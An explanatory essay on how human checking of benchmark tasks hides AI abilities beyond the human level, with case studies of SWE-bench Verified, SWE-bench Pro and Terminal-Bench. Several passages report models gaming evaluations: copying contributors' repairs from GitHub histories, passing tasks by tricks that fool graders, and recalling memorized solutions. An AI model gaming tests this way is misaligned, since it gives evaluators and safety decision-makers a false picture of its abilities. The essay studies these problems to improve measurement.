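# How human validation limits the measurement of AI abilities beyond the human level

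## How people check test tasks, and what the checking removes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, bugs to fix in a computer program, or objects for a simulated robot to move. Each system attempts every task, and its score is usually the percentage it passes. AI companies publish these scores with most new models and use some of them to decide whether a model is safe to release.

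Before a benchmark is given to an AI system, people normally read the tasks, attempt some of them, discard the faulty ones and write down the correct answers. This is human validation, which includes any check by people that a task is clear, solvable and correctly graded. The practice had no serious drawback while AI systems were weaker than the people doing the checking. It becomes a problem when the aim is to measure abilities that no person has, because people cannot do the tasks that would reveal such abilities, and they are poor judges of whether a task they cannot do is fair.

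*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the usual reasoning test as text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts in several hours. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete because leading systems have no room left to improve on many such tests. Its proposed replacements include problems that people do not know how to solve.

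### Four jobs that people do

People do four jobs in a benchmark. They judge whether a task is solvable, supply the answer key, grade the responses, and provide the scale for measuring difficulty. Each job can hide an AI's abilities in a different way.

Reviewers judge whether a task is solvable, sometimes by only reading it and sometimes by doing it, and that judgement decides whether the task enters the benchmark. For *RoboWits* (2026), a set of robot tasks that call for improvised solutions, three annotators steered a simulated robot by remote control through 60 sampled tasks, with two minutes per attempt. They recorded how many attempts each task took or marked it unsolvable, and they solved all 60. *SCOPER* (2026), which tests AI systems that direct a robot in simulation, uses a machine for this check. It contains only tasks that a reference solver, the "teacher", completed in both of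 the benchmark's modes. The teacher's ability then limits the benchmark as a reviewer's would, because a task is included only if somebody or something could already do it.

An answer key is the reference answer, or the set of automatic tests, against which the scoring rule compares a response. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) lists where the keys in seven benchmarks came from. Domain experts wrote some of them. Others came from unit tests on code, older human preference ratings, majority votes, or two AI judges that agreed. Benchmarks can inherit errors from earlier collections or introduce them when adapting questions. One arithmetic item asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key, which the benchmark took from an earlier collection, gives 150, and 240 is not among the options. Another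 item asks for the length of a falling object's path. The correct value is 209.1 metres, but the key gives 198.7 because the makers of one benchmark introduced an error when they turned an open question into a multiple-choice one. A system that works out the correct answer to either item loses the mark. Any competent person can catch these two mistakes, but at the edge of human knowledge there may be nobody who can catch an error in the key.

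People grade the responses that cannot be marked by automatic comparison, such as essays, designs and long prose arguments. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. Their paper is mainly about training, but the observation also applies to testing. A grader who cannot follow a response cannot tell whether it is correct or merely plausible, so two systems of quite different ability may get the same mark. Some researchers instead have models criticise each other's answers and use the results to rank the models.

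People also provide the scale for judging how hard tasks are, without which a score of 60% means little. Difficulty is usually measured by how well people do on the same tasks (the human baseline) or how long they take. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of questions from many disciplines, is harder than its 2020 forerunner MMLU, but that it is difficult to say by how much. The evaluation group METR avoided this problem by rating each of its tasks by the time a human programmer needs for it. It timed programmers on some tasks and estimated the time for others, especially longer ones. There are no measured times for tasks longer than the longest one people have finished, so ratings beyond that point are estimates.

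Benchmarks differ in which of these jobs they leave to people. Software repair tests depend heavily on reviewers to judge whether a task is fair, and science exams depend heavily on experts who can find the official answer themselves. A machine-checked proof needs no human grader, and a contest to speed up a program needs no answer key, but someone still has to choose the theorem or the program, so automating one job doesn't remove the human limits on the others.

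### What a solvability filter removes

A solvability filter keeps only the tasks that people have solved or judged solvable. Suppose someone has collected 1,000 sound tasks, meaning that a capable solver could do each one as stated and the grading accepts every correct solution. Of these, 600 are ordinary, 300 are hard, and 100 are beyond the reviewers' ability. The reviewers keep the tasks they recognise as solvable and drop the rest.

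| Kind of task | Before review | Recognised as solvable | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 95% | 570 |
| Hard | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Beyond the reviewers' ability | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 72.5% | 725 |

The share of beyond-human tasks falls from 10% to 0.7%, even though the reviewers accept no bad tasks. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the tasks kept differ systematically from the tasks dropped. If one AI system solves every ordinary and hard task but no beyond-human ones, and another solves all 1,000 tasks, they score 90% and 100% on the full collection but 99.3% and 100% on the filtered one. The filtered scores differ by only five tasks, which most readers would attribute to chance or a few faulty items.

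The percentages are made up, and the result depends on one of them, the 5%. If reviewers could recognise a sound task without being able to do it, and so accepted 95% of the beyond-human tasks, the filtered set would contain 95 of them among 815, or 12%, and the filter would do no harm. People can sometimes recognise tasks this way. Someone who has scrambled a Rubik's cube by hand knows that some sequence of turns restores it, even if they can't find one. How much a filter removes therefore depends on how well people can tell, in a given field, that a problem has a solution before anyone has found it.

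A filter's acceptance rate does not show how many sound tasks it rejected. *SkillGenBench* (2026), a test of systems that write reusable instructions for AI agents, kept 187 of 678 candidate tasks (27.6%) after manual inspection. Automatic checks had already screened the candidates for solvability and stable grading. Reviewers then checked clarity, coverage and whether the materials gave the solution away, among other things. These are all good grounds for rejection, and the reviewers sent failed tasks back for repair or discarded them. Finding out how many of the rejected tasks were sound would take a second judge who was better than the reviewers.

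### Why test makers filter all the same

Without a filter, a failure could mean that the system could not do the task or that nobody could have done it. Impossible tasks cause a larger share of failures as systems improve. In an invented set of 500 tasks, 50 are broken, with wording or grading so faulty that no response passes. A system that solves half of the 450 sound tasks fails 225 of them and all 50 broken ones, so broken tasks account for 50 of its 275 failures, or 18%. A system that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails 22.5 of them on average, so broken tasks account for 50 of its 72.5 failures, or 69%.

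In general, if b is the share of broken tasks and s is the system's success rate on sound ones, the broken share of the failures is b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s)). This share approaches 100% as s approaches 1, so the same broken tasks that make up few of a mediocre system's failures can make up most of an excellent system's. Filtering greatly reduces the problem. If reviewers remove 45 of the 50 broken tasks and no sound ones, the better system's figure drops from 69% back to 18%. Human validation therefore becomes more necessary as systems improve, but it also becomes more expensive.

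In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) used the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark in which AI agents work through a computer's command line, to examine the 125 tasks that no agent had passed without cheating. For each task they checked, in order, whether the task author's own solution failed the grader, whether breakdowns of the test environment made up at least half of the failures, and whether there was firm evidence that a trick could fool the grader. Fourteen tasks had a reference solution that did not work, 8 suffered mostly from environment failures, and 4 could be passed only by a trick. Another 21 had too little evidence for a verdict, and the remaining 78 showed none of the three problems.

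Two tasks from this audit both score 0% on a leaderboard, but for different reasons. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times in long and costly attempts, although the author's solution passed. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts broke down before any real work began. Low pass rates are just as hard to interpret among the submissions that reviewers rejected. Agents passed 17% of the time on tasks rejected for ambiguity and 18% of the time on those with broken or erratic set-ups, and they might do the same on a task that is merely hard. Audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, have encountered the same problem.

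However, the audit certifies a task only if the author's solution was run and passed every time. A sound task that nobody had solved would have no such run, so it would have ended up among the 21 tasks without a verdict. The audit can therefore separate hard tasks from broken ones only when the task's author has a working solution. Even then the evidence can be thin, since 53 of the 78 certified tasks had only one run of the author's solution.

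### How much a single task can tell

A task contributes most to the measurement of a system when its difficulty matches the system's ability. Item response theory, a body of statistics that grew up around the testing of people, makes this exact. Its simplest model places abilities and difficulties on one scale and sets

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds on it half the time. An item that the system has probability P of getting right gives P(1 − P) information about its ability, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adds a second parameter to each item for how steeply success rises with ability. When that parameter is 1, the paper's formulas reduce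 to the ones given here.

| Ability minus difficulty | P(success) | Information per item | Items needed, relative to a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 101 |

A hundred well-matched items give a standard error of 0.2 units. If the items are four units too easy, the same precision takes about 1,400 of them, and each further unit multiplies that number by roughly 2.7. The formula is symmetric, so items that are four units too hard are just as uninformative. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test can compare models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle, because a bad model and a much worse one both score 0%, and a good model and a much better one both score 100%.

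Hofmann and colleagues developed a method that gives a model one item at a time, choosing whichever is most informative at the model's current estimated ability. On MMLU, with models still in training, it produced more valid and less noisy results than random sampling while using fifty times fewer items. But the method cannot make up for items missing from the pool. If reviewers have removed the tasks they could not do themselves, few items will remain near the level of a system well above them.

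A single difficulty scale is a simplification, because two AI models with similar overall performance can do well on different groups of questions. To account for this, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the basic model with a distance between each AI model and each item. People and AI systems presumably differ in a similar way. Tasks may not become hard for both in the same order, so a task that no person can do may be fairly easy for an AI system.

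Researchers can also use the statistics to look for broken tasks without asking people about each one. Land and Bikel added a parameter for an item's ceiling, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the keyed answer. They collected answers from 114 models and flagged an item when those answers fitted a ceiling of zero better than a ceiling of one, which happens when stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones. A strong AI model weighed the arguments on both sides and judged that, leaving aside matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged items had a wrong label. But a low ceiling can also occur because a question has no single best answer or is too difficult for even the best models. Land and Bikel concede that the answers alone don't show whether the key is wrong or strong models are all falling for the same attractive mistake.

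They also checked by hand the 27 items that every generative model had missed. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be matters of taste, and found none that was simply hard. In Terminal-Bench, by contrast, 78 of 125 unsolved tasks were judged sound. The material probably explains most of the difference. Nearly all of the 27 came from a test in which models pick the better of two answers, often to everyday requests such as a recipe, whereas Terminal-Bench was meant to collect tasks that defeat current agents. The fewer sound, very hard tasks a set contains, the more likely it is that an item every model fails is faulty rather than hard, and a solvability filter reduces the number of sound, very hard tasks.

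### Saturation and the loss of upper bounds

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test over subjects from history to genetics, became saturated, as benchmarks usually do. By Lee's account, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system can't realistically score much above 93% without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

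How common saturation appears to be depends on how it is measured. For each of 60 text benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. They turned the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count is sensitive to how the index treats benchmark size. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions as the effective size of the test. For example, a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 questions with a top score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88% would have an effective size of 100 and an index of 0.82, which counts as high. With the actual number of questions, the index would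 be practically zero. When they checked this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

Their definition of saturation doesn't refer to human performance, because systems can pass the human score and still differ from one another. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading systems are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the best possible score. If systems cluster at 60%, they may share a weakness that the next generation will overcome, or the other 40% of the tasks may be broken. The scores alone would look the same in both cases.

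Saturation also removes the upper bound, which is evidence that a system's ability does not exceed a stated level, because that evidence consists of failures on sound tasks. In the logistic model, the probability of a perfect record keeps rising as the assumed ability rises. A perfect record therefore sets no upper limit on ability, and the upper end of any finite estimate must come from an outside assumption. AI companies particularly need upper bounds because their safety policies justify releasing a model partly by what it cannot yet do.

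*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a member of METR writing in a personal capacity, describes how Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. One of the company's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model had not yet reached the threshold. The post predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current pace, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

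When a system fails some tasks, those failures may set only an apparent upper limit on its ability. If 69% of them come from broken tasks, most of that limit is an artefact of the test. An upper limit also holds only under the conditions of the test. Epoch AI's *9 Big Questions Benchmarks Can Help Answer* gives one example, which is that testing before release does not limit what a system can do later if it gets better at a task through repeated attempts.

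### The price of harder tasks

The natural remedy is to write harder tasks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, built an economic model of why this gets difficult. They treat the validity of a benchmark, its power to tell leading systems apart, as a weighted sum over its items:

validity = Σ weight × φ(difficulty − frontier ability) × (1 − exposure).

Here φ is a curve with a single peak at zero. The information curve P(1 − P) has this shape. Exposure is how predictable an item has become, through contamination (test items or their solutions in the training data) or deliberate preparation for the test. As the frontier rises, every item below it contributes less, and the useful signal shifts to the items that used to be hardest. Items far above the frontier also contribute little, because all systems fail them.

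Better experts can write harder items, but in the second half of their model, Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises with its difficulty at an increasing rate. Because a useful item must be near the frontier, each improvement in AI systems makes the next replacement more expensive than the last. Private producers capture only part of the benefit of a good benchmark, so they invest less than would be best for society.

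The movement of the signal follows from the shape of φ and agrees with item response theory. The accelerating cost is an assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from micro1, a company that recruits experts and sells their labour for AI training and evaluation, so it stands to gain if buyers believe expert judgement is scarce. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main job. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Harder work therefore pays better, but comparing only the top and bottom quarters cannot show that the price accelerates. The figures also describe training and evaluation work in general, not the writing of benchmark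 items.

The METR member's post gives another reason for high costs, the length of the tasks. Two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. Longer tasks would cost more even if experts' hourly rates stayed the same.

Esposito and Zhang claim that hard items are scarce and expensive. A stronger claim is that people cannot validate some items at any price. Their model cannot rank such items by difficulty, because it ranks questions by the probability that a competent human expert answers correctly at the first attempt, and that probability is zero for every question no expert can answer. Esposito and Zhang also note that designers typically select items that are "clearly answerable", which in effect removes items that people cannot solve. If scarcity were the only problem, money would solve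 it up to the level of the best living expert. Beyond that level, their cost curve would have to become vertical if an item's difficulty always depended on how good its writer was, but some hard items do not need an expert writer. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers, publish the product and instantly check a proposed pair of factors, without being able to recover the factors from the product.

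## Software repair tasks: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark in which AI agents repair faults in real computer programs. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss shared code. Users report faults or request features in posts called issues. A contributor then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, usually with tests of the change. Once the project's maintainers have accepted the pull request, the issue can become a SWE-bench task.

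The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and it returns a patch (a set of edits to the code). A scoring program then runs two groups of hidden tests on the patched code. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the contributor's repair. Tests in the second group pass before and after that repair, so they catch patches that break something else. The patch must pass every test in both groups.

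Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) that collections like SWE-bench admit a task after checking only that the old code fails the tests and the contributor's repair passes them. This proves that the task is possible, but the tests might still reject a different correct repair. Because a person has already completed every task, SWE-bench contains no beyond-human tasks. A perfect score would show that a system can do what the contributors did, and human validation can only remove tasks from the upper part of the human range.

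### The 2024 filter

OpenAI used SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous abilities, and found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for these problems, with three developers reviewing each task.

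OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked reviewers to read the issue, the contributor's repair and the tests, but not to attempt the repair themselves. The reviewers then gave two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague the issue was and one for how likely the tests were to reject a reasonable solution. A task was removed if any of its three reviewers gave a 2 or 3 on either rating or reported another major problem. The instructions give an example of a bad task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` option, but the tests require a deprecation warning in the exact wording that contributors agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot see.

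The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue texts and 61.1% for tests that might be unfair. The filter removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI conceded that the rule was probably too strict, but wanted high confidence in the remaining tasks, 500 of which make up SWE-bench Verified.

Reviewers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduces a related benchmark with images, lists these estimates for the 1,699 tasks and for the final 500. OpenAI kept as many of the repairs longer than an hour as it could and sampled the rest at random, so these figures allow a rough estimate of the share of each group that passed the review.

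| Estimated repair time | Share of the 1,699 | Share of the final 500 | Survived the review (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | 6% |

The filter removed hard tasks far more often than easy ones. It kept about half of the quickest repairs, but only 45 of the roughly 377 that would take more than an hour, and 3 of the roughly 48 that would take more than four hours.

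To check whether the filter had only made the benchmark easier, OpenAI compared scores within each band of repair time. These scores would have stayed the same if the filter had only changed the proportion of tasks in each band. They rose, which OpenAI took as a sign that the filter had removed impossible tasks from every band. But they would also have risen if reviewers had dropped the harder tasks within each band, and a band like "1 to 4 hours" is wide. The effect was clearest in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks, so the evidence is weaker for the harder bands, where the filter removed the largest share of tasks.

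Unfair tests could explain at least part of the loss. A long repair involves more decisions, so there are more details that a test can require and an issue can omit. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models judge whether the tests of the 500 surviving tasks required things the issue never stated. Both judges flagged 13% of the repairs under 15 minutes, 25% of those up to an hour and 58% of the longer ones. If the judges are right, a fair filter would also have removed a larger share of long tasks than of short ones.

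### The February 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks to be broken. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced one particular way of writing the repair. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for functions that the task description never requested. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

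One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user asked for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The contributor who made the change wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue, so an agent that chooses another name gets an import error before the tests check any diagrams. The wide tests include those for a task from sympy, a mathematics library, whose pull request fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

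The 82 broken tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound, a system that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best system at the time solved about 405. Its apparent shortfall of 19 percentage points may have been closer to three, and up to 82 of its 95 or so failures may have been caused by broken tasks. The formula in the previous section predicts this pattern for a strong system.

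Estimates of the share of broken tasks vary. Epoch AI put it at 5% to 10%, partly because three reviewers had already screened every task, while Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23%. These figures would place the limit between 77% and 95%.

AI systems soon scored above OpenAI's limit. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the report that Anthropic published with the model of that name in April 2026, gives the model's score as 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least about 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had considered extremely difficult or impossible, even if it solved all of the other 418.

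### Memory or ability

OpenAI had already seen this on a smaller scale, when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Either the model had memorized the contributors' repairs, or it worked out something that the reviewers thought nobody could. In OpenAI's example, from the website-building toolkit Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, which is later than the code the model was working on, so this information came from memory.

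Contamination of this kind is hard to avoid because the projects, their repairs and their release notes are all public. To find out how common it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns to vary its approach. Each of the three models reproduced a contributor's repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so from the task's ID alone.

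These probes prove that the models remember some of the tasks, but not that memory explains all 31 successes. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them. The *Claude Mythos Preview* summary reports that Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models remained after Anthropic filtered out suspected contamination, at every threshold it tried. However, a filter that looks for copied code can easily miss a single remembered name in an otherwise original patch.

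Whether ability could explain a model's success on a task depends on which details the issue leaves out. The exact wording of an error message is nearly arbitrary, so even a very capable system could only guess it. But a parameter's name may follow the project's conventions, so a system that has read the whole code base might infer a name that a reviewer would consider unguessable. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the missing details twice, once from the issue alone and once with the project's code, and comparing the results across release dates. A model that gives an arbitrary name without seeing the code is probably remembering it, while one that needs the code may be inferring it. The clearest evidence would come from repairs written after a model's training ended, because the model could not be remembering any unstated details it supplied.

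Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks with unstated requirements, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list, that nearly all leading systems passed. They suggest that agents tend to make the same choices as the people who wrote the tests, though memorization would produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent the missing detail. On one task, adding a single sentence raised a small model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts, so the missing detail had caused most of the earlier failures. Nobody has reported a comparable experiment on the 31 tasks, so successes on them remain weak evidence of an ability that the reviewers lacked.

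### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks made by the data company Scale AI. The 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in several programming languages. Each task has a human-written list of requirements, which should supply the details that a GitHub issue leaves out. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

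OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents that could see the project's code and run the tests investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In one broken task, the instructions show a line that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

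Subtracting the broken tasks gave a limit of 84% for Verified. The same calculation gives 66% to 73% for Pro, well below the 80.3% that a system had already scored. One reason a score can exceed the limit is that some broken tasks are too easy, because their tests cover too little of the requested change. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. If those tasks are not subtracted, the limit rises to between 75% and 77%. This is still below 80.3%, so the system must also have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions should have made a correct solution fail.

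The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a leading model that copied the contributors' repairs from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

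### The case for stricter validation

Broken tasks can make a model score below its ability, so strict checking should appeal most to people who want to detect high ability. Aggarwal and Hu used an AI model to loosen unstated requirements in the tests of SWE-bench Verified, then regraded the failed patches from the 30 best submissions. If every patch that then passed was correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, at least one by ten places. Many of the differences that companies advertise are smaller than these gains. Underestimating a model's ability in a safety decision could make the model look less dangerous than it is.

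Weak tests distort scores in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues examined SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents, and found that at least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. Because tests can both reject correct repairs and accept faulty ones, no fixed correction to the score can account for both errors. Their training experiment also suggests that audits detect real faults. They trained one small model on 512 audited tasks and another on 512 unaudited tasks of similar difficulty. The first scored 2.4 percentage points higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Simply replacing the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain.

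Reviewers screened both benchmarks before release, but a large share of broken tasks got through each time. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) therefore calls for every leaderboard to include an audit trail. The trail would contain the audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

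### Whether audits discard hard but sound tasks

Both OpenAI audits used models' attempts at the tasks to choose which ones to examine. The first covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and nobody examined the tasks it always passed as closely. If reviewers sometimes mistake a hard task for a broken one, such an audit will remove hard tasks but almost no easy ones. The next model's score will then rise even if the model is no better.

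Aggarwal and Hu's study is a useful test of this objection because their judges saw only the task description and the tests, without any model's results. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading submissions had solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. This could mean that broken tests cause most of the failures, or that the judges were reacting to difficulty. The regrading partly separates these explanations, since 61% of 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks passed the loosened tests.

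Loosening any test lets some wrong patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the AI model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. With those tests loosened, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported fault but missed a related case. Most of the flagged tasks therefore probably rejected correct repairs, although 61% overstates the share of failed patches that were correct. On 22 of the 108 flagged tasks whose tests they loosened, no failed patch passed, so some of these tasks may be hard but sound.

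Zhang and colleagues required stronger proof. For each suspicious test, an AI agent had to write a different repair that followed the issue, run it, and show that the test rejected it. The small model had failed all eight attempts at 77 of the 512 tasks in their unaudited set. This method showed that 57 of those 77 tasks (74%) rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model solved some of the time. About seven more lacked a requirement in the issue, which the researchers later added, leaving about 13 with neither fault. Dropping all 77 tasks would remove those 13 as well. After the audit, the final collection of 1,087 tasks still included 138 that the model never solved.

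The objection is therefore right about any rule that treats repeated failure as evidence in itself, but mostly wrong about audits that examine each task and require evidence. Its strength also depends on whether faulty tasks are deleted or repaired. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a predecessor of the command-line benchmark described earlier. Nineteen of the faulty tasks were in the hard category, so deleting all 28 would have made the benchmark much easier. The researchers repaired the tasks instead, and the pass rate on five of them rose from 15% or less to more than 50%.

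Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and discarded 89. To check a rewritten instruction, they had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the contributor's repair, try to solve the task from the new text alone. This is a strict test of clarity, but it also filters out clear tasks that are too hard for the engineer, because they fail in the same way as unclear ones.

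The best system, Claude Opus 5, solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. If all 89 discarded tasks had been sound and the system had failed every one, it would have scored 87%. The removals must have raised its score by less than this 12-point difference, because 37 of the 89 tasks had weak tests or revealed the solution, faults that mostly make a task easier. Either way, SWE-bench Pro is now saturated for the leading systems, and with only four failures left, it can hardly set an upper bound on their ability.

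### AI agents as auditors

AI judges make it affordable to check every task, including those that models pass. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2. Aggarwal and Hu paid $94 for two AI models to judge all the tasks in Verified and the public part of Pro, plus a set of tasks whose status was already known. On the part of that set held back for the final check, the judges caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. But these were clear cases, and nobody has measured the judges' accuracy on borderline ones.

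AI agents can also find faults that are very hard to notice by reading. Dan and colleagues had an AI agent compare the instructions with the tests, and then had capable agents attempt every task. The attempts exposed 39 suspect tasks that the comparison had missed, because some faults show up only when a reasonable solution fails.

Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had received an average of three hours of human review. Even so, the blogger jonathanpgabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, had Claude Opus 4.5 look for gaps in the tests, and it marked 15 tasks as doubtful. The blogger judged two of these to be false alarms and felt unqualified to assess three others. Buchanan and colleagues used an AI workflow on the same benchmark that flagged 71.4% of the tasks they eventually repaired, but only 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were among those repaired. By these figures, it flagged about 35 tasks,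 and discarding them all would have removed about 15 that needed no repair.

Zhang and colleagues required an executed counterexample, which makes the human part of the work easier. A reviewer no longer has to imagine every correct repair, and only needs to decide whether one patch that the tests rejected is a fair reading of the issue. Even someone who could not have written the patch may be able to decide this. In their audit, the AI models also made this decision, and two of the researchers checked a sample. For 33 of 45 suspicious requirements, both researchers agreed that neither the issue nor the code settled the matter.

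Confirming that a task is sound is harder than showing that it is broken. An audit can fail to find a counterexample because none exists or because the auditor is not good enough to write one. An AI auditor may also regard an unstated detail as obvious because it would have made the same choice as the systems under test. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers found 49 more broken tasks than the agents did. The engineers may have noticed faults that the agents overlooked, or the agents may have found an answer in the code that the engineers missed.

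## Exam questions that experts must confirm: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI

Reviewers of a software task can run code to show that its tests reject a correct repair. An exam question has no code to run, and its answer key is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. Exam benchmarks therefore try each question on other people or AI systems before accepting it. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both require specialist knowledge. GPQA's strictest subset keeps a question if other experts agree on the answer, while Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions only if AI systems got them wrong. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that ordinary people have solved.

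### GPQA: other experts must agree

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) introduced 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. A specialist who had a doctorate or was working towards one wrote each question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field answered it and commented, the writer revised it if necessary, and a third specialist answered the revised version. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried it with unrestricted use of the web. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 65% for the specialists in the field.

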